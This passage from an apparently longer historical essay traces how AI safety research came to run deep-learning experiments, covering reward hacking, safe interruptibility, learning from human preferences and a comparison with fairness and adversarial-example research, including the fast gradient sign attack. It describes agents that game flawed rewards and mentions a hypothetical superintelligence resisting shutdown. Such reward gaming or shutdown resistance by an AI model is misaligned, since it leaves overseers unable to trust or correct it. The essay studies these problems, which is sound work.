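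Several of these were old worries described in new terms. Safety researchers had long discussed wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Amodei and colleagues treated it as one kind of reward hacking, alongside failures that machine learning engineers already knew. In one such failure, a program shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them even more popular, until clicks are no longer a good measure of which ones are useful. Soares had used the evolved circuit that turned into a radio to argue that trial and error was too dangerous. Amodei and colleagues cited the same circuit as evidence of a general problem that people could study.

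"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) argued that people could discuss accidents without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that such scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation. It described work on reward hacking as mostly theoretical and suggested that experiments might make the problem clearer and more relevant. It also described MIRI's research as more philosophical than its own and not much concerned with modern machine learning.

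"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" kept the picture of AI as a maximizer. It traced side effects and reward hacking to maximizing the wrong objective, which would cause harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", and MIRI could have agreed. The other three problems arise because human feedback is expensive and training examples never cover everything. MIRI's starting assumption of unlimited computing power hid such limits, so its idealized agent with unlimited resources, rather than maximization itself, was probably the part of its framing that discouraged experiments.

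Much of the material for such an agenda already existed. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), *Concrete Problems* drew on 170 papers. The experiments it suggested were small, and most could have been run a year or two earlier.

### What the safety teams produced

These are some of the best-known results of the teams at DeepMind and OpenAI:

- **2016, theory:** "Safely Interruptible Agents", by Orseau at DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong at FHI, defined mathematically when a learning agent will neither avoid nor seek interruption. They proved that some standard learning methods already meet the definition.
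- **June 2017, deep networks:** "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", by researchers at both laboratories.
- **November 2017, toy environments:** In "AI Safety Gridworlds", a DeepMind team tested deep reinforcement learning agents in small worlds made of squares. One task, as *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes it, is to get from one place to another without leaving the world in a state that nobody can reverse.
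- **2018, concepts:** Pedro Ortega, of DeepMind's safety team, and Vishal Maini sorted safety problems into three groups. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates them with a robot vacuum cleaner. It may puncture its bag to collect the same dirt forever (specification), or break a vase because it has never met one (robustness), and people may be unable to understand it or switch it off (assurance).
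- **2018, mostly concepts:** Christiano and Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI and Leike at DeepMind proposed ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.
- **2018, deep networks:** Borja Ibarz and colleagues extended the 2017 work on preferences. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), their agents first learned from human demonstrations, and the method assumed that people always prefer a human's play to the agent's.
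- **2019, deep networks:** OpenAI applied learning from human preferences to language models.

At the laboratories, theoretical work continued alongside experiments. The gridworlds did not require a laboratory's computers, so MIRI or FHI could have built something like them if they had wanted to and had found a programmer with the right experience.

### Learning from human preferences

The 2017 experiment addressed a problem that Bostrom and others had raised: people often cannot write down what they want as a score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as one source of the concern. They let a person compare examples of an agent's behaviour and trained a network to work out the score from the answers. Three processes ran at the same time:

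1. The agent acts in a game or a simulated robot body, and a network that controls it learns to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second network, which predicts the reward, adjusts itself to fit the person's choices.

Suppose the second network predicts total rewards of R₁ and R₂ for the two clips. The probability it gives to the person preferring the first is then

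e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, this comes to 73 percent. The team also assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the figure to 0.9 × 73 + 0.1 × 50 = 71 percent. If the person prefers the second clip, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂. The team usually trained three such predictors and asked people about the clips on which they disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked less well than choosing clips at random.

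The method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 human comparisons for each task and no access to the real score. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent beat A3C, which had access to the score, at the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. It never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

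The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a good scoring rule. That took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. It was maximizing a flawed version of what people wanted. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this. Researchers could therefore use a small network to study a failure close to the one the older theory predicted for a superintelligence, and to test a remedy. The same remedy might not work on a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky would have doubted that it would.

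For one Atari game, the computing power cost about $25, and five hours of human comparisons cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. Running all seven games once therefore cost about $427 (7 × $61). Any safety organisation could have afforded that, even with many failed runs.

Christiano and colleagues said they followed the same approach as Riad Akrour and others, who in 2012 had used human preferences to train systems on much simpler tasks. The Atari version relied on learning methods and software from 2015 and 2016, but a safety group could have tried a small version years earlier without deep learning.

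### Researchers who moved

Christiano is the clearest case of someone who changed his mind before he moved to a new job. According to *What just happened?*, he was doing significant safety research by 2013. By June 2016 he had written an essay about agents that see their reward only some of the time. Amodei and colleagues relied heavily on it for their section on oversight, where they suggested testing the idea on Atari games. At the time, Christiano was still a doctoral student at Berkeley and an associate of FHI. The experiment followed a year later, after he had joined OpenAI.

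Christiano worked mainly on theory for about three years, then took about one more year to get from a published plan to a result. Joining a laboratory may have shortened that second period. He had five co-authors, including Amodei and Legg, whereas an engineer working alone on a side project later needed eight months just to reproduce the experiment. This is decent evidence that colleagues mattered, but it leaves most of Christiano's delay to be explained by his earlier views or interests.

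Jan Leike's move to DeepMind is better evidence for the effect of a laboratory. Leike had studied with Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, and written a dissertation on general reinforcement learning. By January 2017 Leike was at DeepMind and still held a post at FHI. Five months later Leike was the second author of the preferences paper. Leike's entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) still described the problem as finding a good objective function and giving agents an incentive to act in people's interests. So Leike could think of AI in terms of objectives and incentives and still train neural networks. But Leike may have wanted to run such experiments for years and joined DeepMind for that reason.

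Joining a laboratory evidently did not turn every theorist into an experimentalist at once. Orseau came to DeepMind from a university rather than a non-profit, and had won two prizes for work on general AI. Orseau had the same computers and many of the same colleagues as Leike, but Orseau's first well-known result there was the paper on interruptibility, which even covered ideal agents that no real computer could run. Orseau later helped write the gridworlds paper.

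Once researchers were at a laboratory, its interests may have influenced their work more than their own theories did. Ngo points out that Christiano's scheme for supervising advanced AI rested on the idea that imitating humans is safe. OpenAI nevertheless added training on human judgements in its language model papers, because it improved performance. Some of the turn to deep learning may therefore have come from working at a company that built such systems, rather than from a new theory of how to make them safe.

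### DeepMind before it had a safety team

DeepMind is a cleaner comparison than any of these researchers. It was training neural networks to play Atari games by 2013, but most of its safety researchers didn't join until the end of 2016. Within a year, they had published the preferences paper and the gridworlds paper.

Before then, DeepMind lacked only people whose job was safety. Its founders may have thought it was too early for safety experiments, perhaps because they pictured advanced AI as an ideal maximizer. But the ordinary pressure on a young company to show results could also explain why it had no safety staff.

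### Too many changes at once

New donors, conferences and laboratory jobs arrived at almost the same time, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol only three months before "Concrete Problems" appeared. A researcher who began training networks in 2017 could have been responding to any of these, and several depended on one another. For example, the Puerto Rico conference led to FLI's grants, and the grant recipients then met laboratory staff at Asilomar.

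Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano took AI risk seriously before there was much funding or a conference for it, so neither can explain their initial concern. Steinhardt and Amodei already doubted MIRI's approach in 2013, so AlphaGo cannot have caused those doubts. But none of the three published a deep learning experiment on safety until they had suitable jobs or training, as the resource explanation predicts.

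Laboratories also chose whom to hire, and researchers chose where to apply. If 5 out of 20 safety researchers want to train neural networks and the laboratories hire exactly those five, everyone at a laboratory will run experiments and everyone elsewhere will do theory, even if no one has changed their mind. The real sorting was less complete, as Orseau's case shows, but it probably explains part of the difference between the laboratories and MIRI after 2017. It also made MIRI less likely to change, because people who might have argued for experiments there had somewhere better to run them.

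## Comparison with research on fairness and adversarial examples

Two other communities studied harms or failures of learning systems in the same years as AI safety, and neither pictured AI as an ideal maximizer. Researchers on adversarial examples deliberately made neural networks fail, and worked with deep learning from the start. Fairness researchers, who studied discrimination by algorithms, ran experiments on learning systems years before most AI safety researchers did, but few of them worked on deep networks before about 2016. A slow turn to deep learning was therefore not peculiar to AI safety, though the near absence of experiments was.

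### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that they could make AlexNet mistake a dog for an ostrich by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. The team found these examples by searching for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. The altered pictures often fooled other networks too, even ones trained on different data.

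The seven researchers worked at Google, New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook. They included Ilya Sutskever, who co-developed AlexNet, and Ian Goodfellow, then at Montreal. The team tested networks ranging from small classifiers of handwritten digits to one with about a billion weights.

The search was slow. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, all by then at Google, replaced it with a single calculation called the fast gradient sign method:

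η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the network's error. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the error. The method changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error. These changes together are η, and the adversarial example is x + η.

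Small changes can do so much damage because a picture has many pixels. Suppose a unit adds up the 784 pixels of a digit, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.05, and the method changes each pixel by ε = 0.25. Each change then shifts the sum by 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. The method chooses the direction of each change so that the shifts add up, which gives a total of 784 × 0.0125 = 9.8. If the directions were random, most of the shifts would cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.35.

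Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network that normally misclassified about 1 percent of the digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Training a network on both ordinary and altered digits reduced the error on altered digits to 17.9 percent.

They did not report their hardware, but they thanked the developers of Theano and of DistBelief, Google's system for training networks on many machines at once. Even so, a safety group with a single gaming graphics card could have repeated the main result. Digit classifiers are far smaller than AlexNet, which took little computation to retrain, and attacking a picture takes roughly as much computation as one training step on it.

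The group would not even have needed a neural network. Logistic regression is a much older statistical method that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 percent, and the same attack raised it to 99 percent.

Researchers also didn't need a correct theory of adversarial examples before they could work on them. Goodfellow and colleagues thought networks were vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found the opposite of what the explanation predicts, since the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The attack worked anyway, and by then people had been using it for five years.

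The failure should have interested MIRI, because in October 2013, two months before the first of these papers, Yudkowsky had argued that an AI could pass 10,000 tests and still have learned the wrong thing. Goodfellow and colleagues took a similar view of image classifiers, comparing them to "a Potemkin village" that looks fine on ordinary pictures but turns out to be a fake elsewhere. So from 2014 researchers had a real example of something close to Yudkowsky's worry that was easy to produce, yet MIRI's main work stayed in agent foundations.

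Machine learning researchers did not resent being shown flaws in their methods. Szegedy and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR, a deep learning conference, in 2014. A reading group at Carnegie Mellon discussed it that November, according to *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes wide interest in the years that followed.

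### Fairness research before deep networks

One of the best-known early papers on fairness is as theoretical as anything MIRI wrote. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started from the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. They assumed that somebody, perhaps a regulator, has supplied a distance d between any two people, which is small if they are alike in the ways that matter for the decision. The classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and it is fair if

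D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people x and y, where D measures how much their probabilities differ. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 percent chance of getting the loan, the other must have a chance between 60 and 80 percent. Among all the classifiers that obey this rule, a standard method called linear programming finds the one that is most useful to the bank.

Dwork and colleagues admitted that finding the right distance was one of the hardest parts of their approach. They had begun by assuming a solution to a problem that nobody could solve in practice, as MIRI often did. They worked at Microsoft, IBM and the University of Toronto, and two of them belonged to the Toronto department that produced AlexNet a year later, so lack of access to people who understood neural networks can hardly explain why their paper contains none.

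Other fairness researchers were already experimenting. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 papers on making classifiers fairer, the earliest from 2009. One popular method, "massaging", changes the training data. If a bank's records show that it turned down too many women, massaging changes the recorded outcomes of borderline cases. Researchers can then measure the effect on fairness and accuracy on real data.

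The two kinds of researcher met on 12 December 2014 at Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), a workshop at NIPS, the main machine learning conference. Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the theoretical paper, organised it with Solon Barocas. NIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2014) announced that the workshop would address "growing anxieties" about machine learning in hiring, health care, policing and other areas, and cited a review of big data that President Obama had ordered that year. Hanna Wallach, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, was one of the speakers, according to the company's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015).

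In mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a blogger who attended the workshop reported "tons of nerds" there. The blogger was delighted that it had happened at all, because in 2011 they had known of almost nobody who cared about these questions. By its fifth workshop, FAT/ML (2018) was describing "a growing community". In February 2018 the subject also got its own conference in New York, and the papers were published in PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018).

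The first workshop took place three weeks before the Puerto Rico conference on AI risk, so both communities were reaching out to machine learning researchers at the same time. The fairness researchers did so within the field's main conference, while FLI invited people to a private meeting.

### Word embeddings and "Gender Shades"

The best-known early fairness study of a neural network's output is *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, which Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues published in July 2016. It examined word embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". The study found that the same arithmetic also produced the pairing in its title.

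They downloaded word2vec, an embedding Google had already trained on news articles, rather than training anything large themselves. It had 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. A program then listed 150 pairs of words that differed in roughly the way "she" differs from "he", and ten online workers judged each pair. For 29 of the pairs (19 percent), such as "nurse" and "surgeon", at least half of the workers said the pair was a stereotype.

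To remove the bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared ten pairs such as "she" and "he" to find the direction in which gender mostly varies. They then removed the component along that direction from words that should be neutral. Workers now called only 6 percent of the generated pairs stereotypes, and "he is to doctor as she is to" produced "physician" instead of "nurse". The score on a standard test of analogies stayed at 57.0 percent.

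Word2vec had been free to download since 2013, and the test needed little more than a laptop and some money for the workers, yet nearly three years passed before Bolukbasi and colleagues published their paper. They knew of hundreds or thousands of papers about word embeddings, but the only earlier work they credited with noticing this bias was a 2015 blog post by Ben Schmidt.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested finished products. Joy Buolamwini was at MIT and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft, which made one of the three systems. All three guessed a person's gender from a photograph, and the companies let the public try them out. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled the skin type of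 each. In April and May 2017 the systems had these error rates:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everybody | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

IBM and Face++ described their systems as deep learning, while Microsoft described its own only as advanced statistics. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't have the weights or training data for any of the three systems. Their study required a good question and careful labelling, but no graphics cards, because the photographs came from government websites.

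### How late fairness research was

Most early fairness research did not involve deep networks. Hort and colleagues found only three to seven papers a year from 2009 to 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018. Through 2022, 140 papers used logistic regression and 102 used neural networks. At most 56 of the 341 papers date from before 2017, so the total for neural networks is weak evidence about the early years. The survey also covers only data in tables, such as loan records, so it leaves out papers that deal only with images or text, where deep networks were most common.

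Papers from the time fill part of that gap. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that earlier work on fairness was largely about classifying people by recorded features. Two years later, Buolamwini and Gebru knew of only a handful of fairness studies of computer vision. As late as 2021, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues wrote in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* that it was unclear whether the usual methods worked on deep networks at all. In their experiments on faces and medical images, the networks learned to appear fair on the training data, with undesirable side effects.

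By this evidence, fairness research took about four years from AlexNet to its first well-known study of neural networks and about six to its best-known test of commercial deep learning. AI safety took about as long, since "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out within weeks of the word embedding study. Strictly speaking, fairness research was slightly later, because the study's word2vec embeddings come from a network with a single hidden layer, which is not deep.

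Fairness researchers came late to deep learning because they studied the systems that were doing harm, and those mostly used older methods. The systems made decisions about loans, jobs and prison sentences, mostly from tables of facts about people, which older methods handle well. The researchers switched to neural networks as those came into use. They had started hands-on work with machine learning early, whereas MIRI came late to that as well as to deep learning.

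### The three communities side by side

| | AI safety | Fairness | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2000, with MIRI's founding | 2009 or earlier, with workshops from 2014 | 2013 |
| First well-known work on neural networks | 2016 to 2017 | 2016 | 2013 |
| Computing power needed | None for theorems, little for small experiments | An ordinary computer | One graphics card or less for digits, far more for the largest networks |
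| Funding | Private donors, then large grants from 2015 | Companies, universities and public research grants | Companies and universities |
| Training | Mostly mathematics | Mostly computer science, with some law and social science | Deep learning |
| Publication venues | Own reports, forums and small conferences | AI and data mining conferences, own conference from 2018 | Leading machine learning conferences |
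| Reception by machine learning researchers | Some mockery, but in 2016 most thought the problem real and less urgent than others | A workshop at the main conference from 2014 | Interest within a year |
| Picture of AI | An ideal agent that maximizes a utility function | A classifier that makes decisions about people | A trained network with blind spots |

The comparison counts most against the explanations based on computing power and model access. Some of the most influential work on fairness and adversarial examples needed only digit classifiers, a free download and three public demonstrations. Google's researchers had far better machines than MIRI and may have used them for many attempts that they never published, but almost anybody could have produced the published results.

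Lack of money may still help explain the late turn, because AI safety organisations had to raise money for every researcher. None of these studies needed much beyond salaries, which companies and universities were already paying. Goodfellow could spend a few months on adversarial examples without asking a donor, but the same project would have been a much bigger commitment for an AI safety organisation.

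The history of adversarial examples fits very well with the explanation that AI safety turned to deep learning late because it lacked trained people, since everyone on the first two papers already knew how to train networks. Fairness research fits this explanation less well. Hardt was a theorist, but he was running a workshop at a machine learning conference three years after a purely theoretical paper. He did not have to become an experimentalist, because others in the field already were. AI safety could have grown the same way if it had recruited experimentalists in 2013.

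There is no sign that Szegedy or Goodfellow was disguising a worry about superintelligence, although research on adversarial examples looks like safety work and stigma around AI safety might have led researchers to present it under another name. Sutskever was also willing to attend the Puerto Rico conference a year later. Colleagues received the results on adversarial examples warmly, which suggests they would have welcomed a safety experiment that demonstrated a real failure. Dismissal of AI safety may explain why few machine learning researchers joined the field, but it doesn't explain well why safety researchers ran no experiments of this kind.

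Doubt about deep learning also becomes a weaker explanation, because adversarial examples affect logistic regression too, and fairness researchers did most of their early experiments with methods of that kind. Neither comparison helps much in judging whether fear of speeding up AI was a cause. Goodfellow and colleagues did report a small example of the feared effect, since training on altered digits also lowered the error on ordinary ones, from 0.94 to 0.84 percent.

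The comparisons both weaken and support the framing explanation. Fairness researchers did not think of AI as an ideal maximizer and still came late to deep networks, so a community can be late without that picture. But they experimented on the systems that worried them. MIRI was worried about a system that did not exist yet, and it had only its theory to judge whether existing systems were a useful substitute. Framing therefore remains a good explanation for the lack of experiments of any kind. A deliberate preference for theory explains it about as well. Theorists like Dwork did not hold up fairness research, but plenty of other people in that field were running experiments, and few were in AI safety.

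### Weaknesses of the comparison

People could already observe unfairness and adversarial examples in existing systems. A court could check which defendants its software had wrongly labelled as future criminals, and a researcher could see a network misclassify a dog as an ostrich. Nobody in 2014 could observe a superintelligence resisting shutdown. This is the most serious difference, because it gave safety researchers a reason to work on theory that the other communities lacked. It matters less for simpler safety problems, such as an agent that exploits a flaw in how it is scored.

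The researchers who discovered adversarial examples also never had to turn to deep learning, because they were already working on it when they came across this surprising failure. Their case shows that people with the right skills could run the experiments with few resources, but not how hard or slow it would have been for a logician to learn those skills. Fairness researchers are a better comparison on that question, since many of them did have to change methods.

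The table compares only three communities, and they differ in almost every row, so it cannot show which difference explains why AI safety lacked experiments. It would look the same if the only reason were that AI safety researchers worked outside universities and companies.

Hindsight also affects the choice of examples. People remember the word embedding study and "Gender Shades" because they succeeded. If dozens of other cheap projects failed, such a project would have been a bigger risk for a small safety group than these cases suggest.

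### How separate the communities are now

Many people now count work on adversarial examples as AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on safe AI, up to November 2023, and found that this research had grown since 2016. Attacks on networks and defences against them formed one of four main clusters of research. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers. Undesirable behaviour was the rarest of the eight kinds of risk, and the review's examples of it include MIRI's paper on corrigibility.

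If AI safety is this broad, it was never late to deep learning, because Szegedy and colleagues were already studying adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013. Only the people who saw themselves as AI safety researchers were late. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method also favours the broad view. They searched for words such as "robust", which many statisticians use, and they excluded online forums and most papers that weren't peer reviewed, although much of the narrower community published its work there.

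Fairness research, now usually considered part of AI ethics, has stayed more separate. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified the papers by counting terms from a safety list and an ethics list, then analyzed who had co-written papers. About 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5 percent of the papers provided over 85 percent of the links between the two fields.

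The division is probably less sharp than it looks from these figures, since just over half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists. But the two sides do disagree. Roytburg and Miller describe a common complaint from the ethics side that speculation about extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Engineers on the safety side object that calls for justice are often too vague to build into a system.

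In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers from both camps why so few of them run studies with human participants. They surveyed 93 people, most of them recruited through a single conference, and interviewed 17. Respondents mainly blamed a lack of time, money and access to participants, but those with technical backgrounds also saw less value in such studies. So even when people describe their present work, it is hard to tell a shortage of resources from a low opinion of a method, because people who doubt a method's value have little reason to look for money to use it.
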